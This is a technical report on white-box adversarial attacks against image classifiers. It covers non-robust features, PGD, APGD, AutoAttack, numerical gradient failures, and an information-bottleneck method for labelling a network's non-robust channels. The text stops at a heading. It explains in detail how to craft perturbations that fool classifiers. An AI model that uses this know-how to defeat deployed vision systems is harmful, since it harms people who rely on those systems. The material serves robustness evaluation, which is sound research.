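# White-box adversarial attacks on the non-robust features in a classifier's intermediate layers

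## Adversarial examples, intermediate layers and non-robust features

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it although a person would not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and computed a change to each that was too faint to see. AlexNet labelled every altered picture printed in the paper as "ostrich". The direction of such a change matters far more than its size. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got about half of them right. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

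Most methods for finding these changes optimise a quantity computed from the classifier's final scores. A smaller family, whose central methods date from 2021, also uses the hidden layers. These methods identify the internal activations that small changes disturb most and design the change to the image to exploit them. Whether this helps people test a classifier depends on what those activations represent.

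### Budgets, access and robust accuracy

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, with three colour values per pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that is added to x. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed size of δ, measured in a stated norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

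Fixed perturbation budgets make results comparable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with budgets of ε = 8/255 in L∞ and ε = 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the L∞ budget is 4/255. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps. The L2 budget can be concentrated on a few pixels or spread over all of them. If it is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each can change by a little over two steps.

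In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. These gradients give the rate at which any chosen quantity in the model changes as each input value changes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a broader definition that includes knowledge of the training data. It acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption about the attacker, but says it makes the assumption to test systems against worst-case adversaries.

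Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Testers therefore run an attack and report the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly, and from here on "robust accuracy" means that measured share. It is an upper bound on the true value, because every failure the attack finds is real but it may miss others. So if two attacks run on the same model and images with the same budget, the one that leaves the lower robust accuracy gives the closer estimate, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

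The main defence is adversarial training: training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used an early version to lower a digit classifier's ordinary test error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual form, a minimum over a maximum:

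min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label, S for the set of perturbations within the budget, and E for the average over the data. The loss L is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most on a given image. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside.

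Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 75.28% for the best catalogued CIFAR-10 model at an L∞ budget of 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. However, the defence lowers accuracy on unmodified images. The best catalogued model labels 93.6% of them correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel could match 96 robust models with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, and these robust models are on average 7.59 points less accurate than their ordinary counterparts.

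### From pixels to logits

WRN-28-10, from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016), is an example of a network with intermediate layers. It has 28 convolutional layers and 36.5 million weights. With ordinary training, it mislabels 4.17% of CIFAR-10 test images.

The input image is a 32 × 32 grid of pixels with three values each. A convolutional layer slides small filters, here 3 × 3 positions wide, across the grid. Each filter produces a new grid of numbers, large where the local pattern matches the filter and small where it does not. Each new grid is called a channel, or feature map, and its numbers are activations. The first layer of WRN-28-10 produces 16 channels of 32 × 32. Three groups of layers follow, which produce 160 channels of 32 × 32, then 320 of 16 × 16, then 640 of 8 × 8. Within each group, every block of convolutions adds its result to its own input. The network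 then averages each of the last 640 channels over its 64 positions, and a final classification layer combines the averages into ten weighted sums, called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

Anyone who wants to work on an intermediate layer can cut this chain at a layer l. In the notation of Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, the first part of the network is f_l, the rest is f_l+, and the whole classifier is

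f = f_l+ ∘ f_l, with Z = f_l(X)

The circle means "apply the right-hand function first". X is the image and Z is its intermediate representation. Kim and colleagues split the network at the last convolutional layer. In WRN-28-10, Z then has 640 × 8 × 8 = 40,960 activations, more than thirteen times the number of values in the image, and f_l+ contains little beyond the averaging and the classification layer. An attacker can change Z only by perturbing X within the budget, and f_l determines how far Z moves.

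Kim and colleagues apply their method to adversarially trained networks by default. Their WRN-28-10 correctly classifies 82.56% of clean CIFAR-10 images, about 13 percentage points less than the original WRN-28-10, which was trained without adversarial examples.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Why should a faint change move a classifier so far? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that classifiers pick up patterns that really do predict the label, but that people cannot see and that small changes can reverse. Their definitions use two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a single number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. (This f is one pattern, not the whole classifier of the last section.)

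- A feature is ρ-useful, for ρ > 0, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ: on average over the data, it correlates with the correct label at least that strongly.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for γ > 0, if E[inf over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where inf picks the permitted change that is worst for each image. The correlation survives the attack.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker within the budget can wipe out its correlation with the label or turn it round.

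*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) extends the definitions to many classes by giving the feature one output per class and scoring the output for the correct class.

A numerical example, invented for this report, illustrates this. It combines many weak signals into one strong but brittle signal, a method that Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, credits to earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose each input is a list of 401 numbers. The first equals the label y in 90% of cases and −y in the rest. Each of the other 400 is 0.2y plus independent random noise with standard deviation 1. Feature A is the first number, and feature B is the average of the other 400, rescaled to variance 1. The attacker may change every number by up to 0.3.

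| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Correlation under attack | 0.50 | −0.49 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that uses only this feature | 90% | over 99.9% |
| The same, under attack | 90% | about 2% |

Averaging shrinks the noise in B to a standard deviation of 0.05, so a signal of 0.2 stands out. It also makes B vulnerable, because the attacker can shift all 400 numbers by 0.3 in the same direction and move the average from 0.2 to −0.1. Goh shows that, for linear features, correlation under attack equals ordinary correlation minus ε times a ratio. For an L∞ budget, that ratio is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the standard deviation of the weighted sum. B's correlation under attack is therefore 0.97 − 0.3 × 4.85, or about −0.49.

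Ordinary training favours whatever best predicts the label, which here is B. Adversarial training pushes the model towards A and lowers its accuracy on clean inputs by ten points. The toy model reproduces the loss of clean accuracy seen in robust models on real images.

### The relabelling experiment

To test whether real photographs contain anything like feature B, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, as far as possible, only non-robust features indicated the right answer.

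Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. For each training image, they chose a target class t without looking at the picture, then ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the classifier label it t, limiting the perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. They stored the perturbed image with t as its label. In their illustration, a picture of a dog, altered so that the network classifies it as a cat, goes into the new training set labeled "cat". To a person, the set looks like unaltered images with wrong labels. Finally, they trained a new classifier on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on the original, unperturbed test images with their correct labels.

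"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests two versions of the experiment, one with a random target class t and one where t is always the next class in the list, so that every dog is given the target frog, for example. The paper also runs both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 3.

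| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret. By the class ranges in the paper's appendix, 118 of the 203 underlying ImageNet classes are dogs, so always guessing "dog" would be right about 58% of the time if the test set keeps those proportions.

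The second network's accuracy on clean test images rose far above chance, so whatever it learned from the perturbations must also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class and help to identify them. If the perturbations were arbitrary patterns that happened to fool the first network, the second network could still learn to match them to the labels in its training set. But clean test images do not contain those patterns, so its accuracy on them would stay near chance.

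The next-class version is the harder test because the visible content of the images reliably predicts the training label, but this relationship doesn't hold in the test set. A network that learns "things that look like dogs are frogs" will do well in training and fail on nearly every test image. The 43.7% test accuracy means that the network often relied on the faint signal instead of the visible one.

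A control supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the construction using an adversarially trained classifier to generate the perturbations. Perturbations within the budget seldom change such a model's prediction, so they should carry little signal about the target class. In the next-class version, the new network scored 5.8% on the correct test labels and 65.5% on test labels shifted by one class, which shows that it had learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels. The network trained on perturbations from the ordinary classifier scored 43.7% on the correct labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones.

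Crawford and colleagues reproduced the effect on both versions. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target version on five sets of medical images and got above-chance accuracy on all of them. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the network trained only on relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for ordinary training.

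The experiment also addresses a weakness in the definitions. Goh pointed out that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that an attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the next-class set could not have generalised to the test images, as it did. They also acknowledged that some adversarial examples may not work through predictive patterns, and Goh found in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that some of the random-target score comes from traces of visible features.

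### Two senses of "feature"

A feature here is a function of the image that predicts the label across a whole dataset. It is a property of the data and would exist even if nobody had ever trained a network. Crawford and colleagues call these "data features" to distinguish them from blind spots of one set of weights.

People who study the inside of networks use "feature" in a different sense, to mean a unit, a channel, or a direction in the activations of one trained model. Kim and colleagues use the word this way. They add noise to each channel of Z, measure how much noise the prediction tolerates, and sort the channels into robust and non-robust. These channels are specific to one network, so if the same architecture is trained again from different random starting weights, there is no reason to expect channel 17 to respond to the same pattern.

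The two senses of "feature" overlap. A channel's average activation is a number computed from the image, so once rescaled it is a feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, and one could measure its usefulness with and without an attack. They rely on this link in a companion experiment, where they identify the features a network uses with the activations of its penultimate layer, the inputs to its final linear classifier. They alter training images until an adversarially trained network's activations on them match its activations on other images, then train a new classifier on the altered images with standard training. Under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, the new classifier keeps 48.2% accuracy, against 4.49% for one trained on the original images. Matching the activations as a whole can evidently transfer robust features from one model to another through the training data.

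That result concerns the whole layer rather than single channels. Szegedy and colleagues had already found reason to doubt that channels are the natural way to divide a layer. They collected the images that most activated a given hidden unit and found that these shared a theme, such as a rounded upper stroke. The images that most activated a random combination of units shared themes just as clear. The information seemed to lie in the space of activations rather than in its individual axes. A layer may even store more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

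A channel that tolerates little noise may thus be a non-robust feature of the data, responding to a predictive but brittle pattern, or it may only be a point where this particular network is easily disrupted. An attacker needs to know whether some channels of a trained model carry the data's brittle, predictive patterns, whether a test can identify those channels, and whether a pixel change within the budget can shift them far enough to change the predicted label.

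Even if all three hold, the attack may be no stronger than an ordinary attack on the logits. The gradient of any final score with respect to the image already passes through every activation in Z, and the chain rule weights each activation by its effect on that score. An ordinary attack therefore uses the non-robust channels too. An attack that targets them specifically improves on this only if it weights them better than the chain rule does, and the only way to find out is to compare it with a strong attack that uses the output scores alone.

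## Setting the baseline: attacks that use only the output scores

Output-only attacks use only the final scores in their objective. A white-box attacker sends gradients from those scores back through every layer to the pixels. A black-box attacker submits altered images, reads the scores and keeps the changes that help, without computing any gradients. A good baseline includes both kinds of attack because they fail for different reasons.

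### One step or many

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The sign function discards the size of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full budget. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) treat FGSM as a minimum test that a model must pass to be robust in any meaningful sense.

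PGD repeats the move with a smaller step size η:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)))

P is the projection back into the permitted range. Testers usually start from a random point within the budget. For an L2 budget, they divide the gradient by its Euclidean length instead of taking its sign.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, and takes images with three pixel values. Its logits are z_A = 8x₁ + 2x₂ and z_B = 10x₂ + 2x₃. The image (0.50, 0.20, 0.99) belongs to class A and is correctly classified, with logits of 4.40 for A and 3.98 for B. Let ε be 0.03, η be 0.02, and the random start be (0.48, 0.21, 0.99). The logits there are 4.26 and 4.08, so softmax gives B a probability of 0.455. For two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is B's probability times B's weights minus A's, or 0.455 × (−8, 8, 2).

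| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Random start | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Gradient of the loss | −3.64 | 3.64 | 0.91 |
| After a step of 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Permitted range | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| After projection | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

The logits are now 4.22 for A and 4.30 for B, so a single step has produced an adversarial example. This classifier is linear, so its gradient points the same way everywhere and FGSM would have reached the same point from the original image. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, so many small steps usually work better than one large one.

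PGD's weak point is its fixed step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss levels off after a few iterations at almost any step size, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals (iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100). If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, the algorithm halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has stopped improving while the step size stayed the same.

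### Which quantity to maximise

The choice of loss matters more than the step size. Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD they tried left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Switching to APGD, which adapts the step size, lowered that only to 54.00%, while keeping PGD and switching to the Carlini–Wagner loss lowered it to 50.42%.

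That loss is the margin by which the best wrong class beats the correct one:

CW = max over i ≠ y of z_i − z_y

It is positive exactly when the model mislabels the image. In their original attack of 2017, Carlini and Wagner fixed no budget and looked for the smallest change that works. For an L2 norm, they minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(−CW(x′), 0), with x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. The optimiser adjusts w, which can be any list of real numbers. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x′ always lies between 0 and 1, and the attacker never has to clip a pixel. To measure robust accuracy at budget ε, a tester counts an image as a failure if the attack found a successful change no larger than ε. Khan and colleagues recount that the attack succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a training method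 that had supposedly cut attack success to 0.5%. Testers also use the margin loss directly in PGD.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes none of a model's decisions, but it does change the margin. To remove this dependence, Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

The DLR loss divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the three largest logits are 3.8, 3.6 and 2.5, and the first belongs to the correct class, the margin loss is −0.2 and the DLR loss is −0.15. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes the margin loss to −20 but leaves the DLR loss unchanged. A targeted version replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a chosen one, and replaces the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest.

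Either of the two can be stronger, depending on the comparison. In Croce and Hein's tests, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better. But Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on fifteen CIFAR-10 models at L∞ budgets, and the margin loss reduced accuracy more than DLR on all fifteen. Plain cross-entropy beat both on three of those models, so a tester who picks one loss in advance risks using a weaker attack.

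### When the gradient vanishes or goes wrong

Cross-entropy has a particular problem with confident models. Its gradient is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of p_i ∇z_i

Each term has a factor that approaches zero as p_y approaches 1. With two classes and logits 20 apart, both factors are about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In exact arithmetic, such small factors would do no harm, because PGD under an L∞ budget uses only the gradient's signs. But a 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so p_y rounds to exactly 1. The first term becomes zero while the second does not, and the resulting gradient points the wrong way. Once the logits are a little over 100 apart, the second term also rounds to zero.

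Multiplying both of the toy classifier's logits by 200 leaves every decision unchanged but can make PGD fail. At the original image, the logits are now 84 apart. When PGD starts there, the second and third values move to their limits, 0.23 and 1.00. The first value should fall, but only z_A depends on it, and the term containing ∇z_A has been rounded to zero. The value stays at 0.50, A's logit is still 32 higher, and the tester records the image as robust even though (0.47, 0.23, 1.00) still fools the model. A random start that lowered the first value far enough would avoid this failure, which is one reason to use restarts. If the logits are multiplied by 1,000 instead, PGD doesn't change any of the values when it starts from the original image.

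Yu and colleagues put a bound on this error. Suppose the attacker multiplies all logits by c before computing the loss. During an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the relative error in the part of the gradient that matters is at most

ε_max / (c · (1 − p₁) · |∇(z₂ − z₁)|)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two largest logits, p₁ is the top class's probability after scaling, and ε_max is the rounding limit: 2⁻¹⁰ for 16-bit numbers, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit and 2⁻⁵² for 64-bit. In the two-class case with a gap of 20, 32-bit numbers and a gradient of size 1, the bound is about 58, so rounding error could swamp the signal. Dividing the logits by 20 first reduces the bound to about nine parts in a million.

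The repair follows directly:

L = CE(t · z / (z₁ − z₂), y)

The attacker treats the gap in the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient. Yu and Xu had helped design LAFEAT, an attack on intermediate layers with its own surrogate loss, before they proposed this rescaling in 2023 with t = 1. The 2025 version recomputes the best t at every step. This can't improve the attack much. If only the top two logits matter, the best t is about 1.28 (a calculation not in the paper), and the useful part of the gradient is only 3.5% larger there than at t = 1. On the fifteen CIFAR-10 models, the new version lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points more than the old one.

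Switching from plain to rescaled cross-entropy makes a much larger difference. On a model from the neural level sets defence, accuracy was 79.12% under attack with plain cross-entropy and 40.12% with the rescaled loss. On most of the other models, rescaling lowered accuracy by a further two to three points. An attack on hidden channels that beats cross-entropy PGD by two to three points may therefore have achieved only what rescaling the logits would.

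But rescaling fixes only numerical failures. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with MMA, the rescaled attack left accuracy at 47.05%, while the best result from the ensemble AutoAttack was 39.76%.

### AutoAttack's four components

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks with fixed settings, so that the result would not depend on how well a tester tunes them:

- APGD with cross-entropy makes one run of 100 iterations towards any wrong class.
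- APGD with the targeted DLR loss makes nine runs of 100 iterations, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- The targeted fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) also makes nine runs of 100 iterations. It looks for the smallest change that reaches the target class, by repeatedly approximating the boundary between that class and the correct one as flat and moving towards it. It uses gradients of the logits themselves, which helps on some models where the gradient of a loss is useless.
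- Square Attack is black-box. It proposes random changes within square patches of the image, keeps those that improve the attack's objective, and shrinks the squares as it goes, for up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Its robust accuracy can therefore never exceed that of any single attack at the same budget, and is often lower than that of the strongest attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. The table gives robust accuracies for three CIFAR-10 models. One uses k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and so makes the scores jump as the input changes. The budget is 8/255 for the first model and 0.031 for the others.

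| | Mądry and colleagues | Neural level sets | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 87.14% | 81.30% | 79.28% |
| Robust accuracy its developers reported | 47.04% | 43.17% | 52.4% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 79.67% | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75% | 40.73% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 47.99% | 20.44% |
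| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 40.22% | 18.50% |

A different component does best on each model, and FAB fails on every image for the third model. Cross-entropy has the worst single failure in the study, leaving 89.48% accuracy on one ResNet-110 model, where the targeted DLR loss leaves 0%.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of the developers, who had used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

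### What a sound baseline needs

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and it still has that role. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool, although newer single attacks, such as BETA in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), reportedly match it.

These results suggest that anyone testing an attack on intermediate layers should use AutoAttack plus PGD with a rescaled loss as the baseline, on the same images and at the same budget. The tester should then double the iterations and add restarts. If accuracy keeps falling, the baseline is not finished. Against k-winners-take-all, Croce and Hein increased Square Attack from 5,000 queries to 10,000 and from one run to ten restarts, and accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, with the second figure measured on 500 images. Models with random components also need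 gradient averaging. For these models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient computations at each APGD step, because a single computation reflects only one random draw.

Weaker baselines remain common. Khan and colleagues tested their defence with FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and report that it keeps 52.9% accuracy on handwritten digits under PGD at ε = 0.20. Without a gradient-free attack for comparison, this figure is only an upper bound on the defence's robustness, which could be much lower.

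Several signs suggest that an attack has failed and that the model's apparent robustness is not real:

- Many entries of the computed gradient are exactly zero. On the neural level sets model, nearly all of them were.
- Two losses give very different accuracies, such as 79.67% and 41.16% on the same model.
- A black-box attack beats the white-box ones. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more, so the gradients must be misleading.
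- A very large fixed step, such as 2ε, works best. PGD then amounts to a random search with some guidance, and Croce and Hein saw this mainly on defences that obscure their gradients.
- Accuracy stays above chance at an L∞ budget of 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework that automates such checks, sets its threshold for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box attacks at 0.15. If that means 15 points of accuracy, the outcome depends on which white-box attack the tester runs. For k-winners-take-all, the gap between APGD and Square Attack is almost 20 points when APGD uses the cross-entropy loss, but only 12 points, below the threshold, when it uses the targeted DLR loss.

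When a defence contains a jump or a discrete choice, its gradient is broken, and running the attack for more steps won't help. Wang's defence in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) has this problem because it picks class prototypes partly from the model's hard predictions. He therefore attacked several smoother stand-ins, including the original classifier without the defence, and tested the resulting images on the defended model. The same method has exposed weaknesses in other defences. RobustBench lists a model with an added "stable neural ODE" block at 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but at 64.20% when the test also includes adversarial examples made on the model it was built from.

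### The best robust accuracies now

For this reason RobustBench lists two figures for each model, its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy found by any credible evaluation, and ranks models by the second. It also flags models on which AutoAttack may be unreliable. At the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, the best model on CIFAR-10 classifies 73.71% of images correctly under attack. The model is a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, whose developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. The best figure on CIFAR-100 is 42.66%.

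Bunzel gives 75.28% as the robust accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 model. This is the AutoAttack figure for MeanSparse, a defence that filters a trained network's activations. APGD, using a smooth approximation of the filter to compute gradients, lowers the best known robust accuracy to 73.10%, which moves MeanSparse from first place to second. On CIFAR-100, the same correction lowers its accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25% and also moves it from first place to second.

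None of the CIFAR-10 entries that Bunzel catalogued in July 2026 is later than 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind the field. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained vision transformer, a network built on attention instead of convolutions. Neither result appears in RobustBench's tables. The model has no filter or discrete step like the one that inflated MeanSparse's score, so there is less reason to expect a large correction to its scores.

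## Finding the non-robust channels with an information bottleneck

Attacking non-robust channels requires a rule for identifying them. Kim and colleagues learn how much noise each channel of Z can tolerate while the network still gives the correct label, and they classify the channels that tolerate the most as robust.

The rule comes from the information bottleneck, a training objective that preserves a representation's information about the label and penalises its other information about the input. Kim and colleagues change one step of the standard derivation, which affects what "robust" and "non-robust" mean in their results.

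### From mutual information to a loss

The objective is

max I(Z, Y) − β I(Z, X)

I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If Z and Y are independent, I(Z, Y) is zero. If Z reveals which of ten equally common classes an image belongs to, I(Z, Y) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The constant β sets the penalty for keeping information about the image.

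Both terms depend on how Z is distributed over all possible images, which nobody can compute for a deep network. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces each term with a bound that can be estimated from samples alone. Both bounds use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL[p ‖ q] = E_p[log p − log q], which measures how far a distribution q is from p and is never negative.

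In the first term, the unknown quantity is p(y | z), the true probability of a label given the representation. Substituting any classifier q(y | z) can only lower the average log-probability of the correct label, so

I(Z, Y) ≥ E[log q(y | z)] + H(Y)

H(Y), the entropy of the labels, does not depend on Z, so it does not affect the optimisation. The remaining term is the negative cross-entropy.

In the second term, the unknown quantity is p(z), the distribution of Z over all images. Alemi and colleagues substitute a distribution r(z) of their own choosing, which gives

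I(Z, X) ≤ E over x of D_KL[p(Z | x) ‖ r(Z)]

The gap between the two sides is D_KL[p(Z) ‖ r(Z)], which cannot be negative. This step works only if r is the same for every image. Alemi and colleagues used a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Putting the bounds together turns the objective into a loss to minimise:

L = L_CE + β L_I

L_CE is the cross-entropy and L_I is the average KL divergence. Alemi and colleagues trained networks from scratch with this loss. Kim and colleagues apply it to an already trained network without changing its weights.

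### One noise level per channel

For a given image X, they form noisy activations

Z_I = f_l(X) + σ · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1 and σ holds one number per channel, σ_k. The rest of the network, f_l+, turns Z_I into a prediction, and L_CE compares that prediction with the label. The only things the optimiser can change are the σ_k.

For L_I, Kim and colleagues take the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same mean, f_l(X). The first has the channel's natural variance σ_zk², and the second has the learned variance σ_k². The part of the Gaussian formula that depends on the means cancels, which leaves

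L_I = ½ Σ_k [ σ_zk² / σ_k² + log(σ_k² / σ_zk²) − 1 ]

Each term is zero when the learned variance equals the natural one and grows as the two move apart in either direction.

The threshold is T = max σ_zk², the largest natural variance of any channel. A channel is robust if σ_k² > T and non-robust otherwise. The reasoning is that if a channel still supports the right prediction under more noise than any channel naturally shows, it should also withstand an attack.

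An invented example with three channels shows the arithmetic:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural variance σ_zk² | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Learned variance σ_k² | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Term in L_I | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Class at T = 0.25 | robust | non-robust | non-robust |

For channel 1, the term is ½(0.04/0.60 + log 15 − 1), or 0.89. The three terms add up to 1.01, so at β = 0.3 the penalty adds about 0.30 to the loss. Channel 3 has four times as much noise as channel 2, but both end up in the same class. The threshold T also depends on a single channel. If channel 3 had a natural variance of 0.70, T would rise to 0.70 and channel 1 would become non-robust without having changed.

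### The algorithm, line by line

The procedure takes one image, its correct label and the trained network.

1. Run the image through f_l once and store Z, which has C channels of H × W activations.
2. Compute the natural variance σ_z² of each channel from Z.
3. Create one adjustable number per channel, σ⁻, and set them all to zero.
4. Start a loop of 200 iterations.
5. Compute σ = log(1 + exp(σ⁻)). This function, called SoftPlus, keeps σ positive.
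6. Draw fresh noise ε and form Z_I = Z + σ · ε.
7. Pass Z_I through f_l+ to get a prediction.
8. Compute L_CE against the correct label.
9. Compute L_I from σ and σ_z.
10. Add them: L_CE + β L_I.
11. Update σ⁻ by gradient descent, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.1.
12. End the loop.
13. Convert the final σ⁻ into σ.
14. Set T to the largest entry of σ_z².
15. Build the robust mask i_r, a list with 1 for each channel where σ² > T and 0 elsewhere.
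16. Build the non-robust mask, i_nr = 1 − i_r.
17. Multiply Z by i_r to get the robust features Z_r.
18. Multiply Z by i_nr to get the non-robust features Z_nr.

The loop takes little compute because only the last few layers run 200 times. It produces a separate mask for each image, so a channel can be robust for one image and non-robust for another.

Kim and colleagues set β to 0.3 for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. For WRN-28-10, they used 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on SVHN. They used 0.3 for both networks on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images. They chose these values from plots of the robust and non-robust channels' accuracy at each β. Those accuracies are also their main evidence that the method works, so choosing β this way favours results that show a clean separation.

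Kim and colleagues describe T, in line 2, as the largest variation in the features as the image changes. But the algorithm has only one image, so it must compute the variance across positions within that image. WRN-28-10 has 64 such positions per channel on CIFAR-10. The variance measures how unevenly a channel responds across one image. A programmer who computed it over a batch of images instead would get a different T, and probably a different mask.

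### What tolerance to noise means

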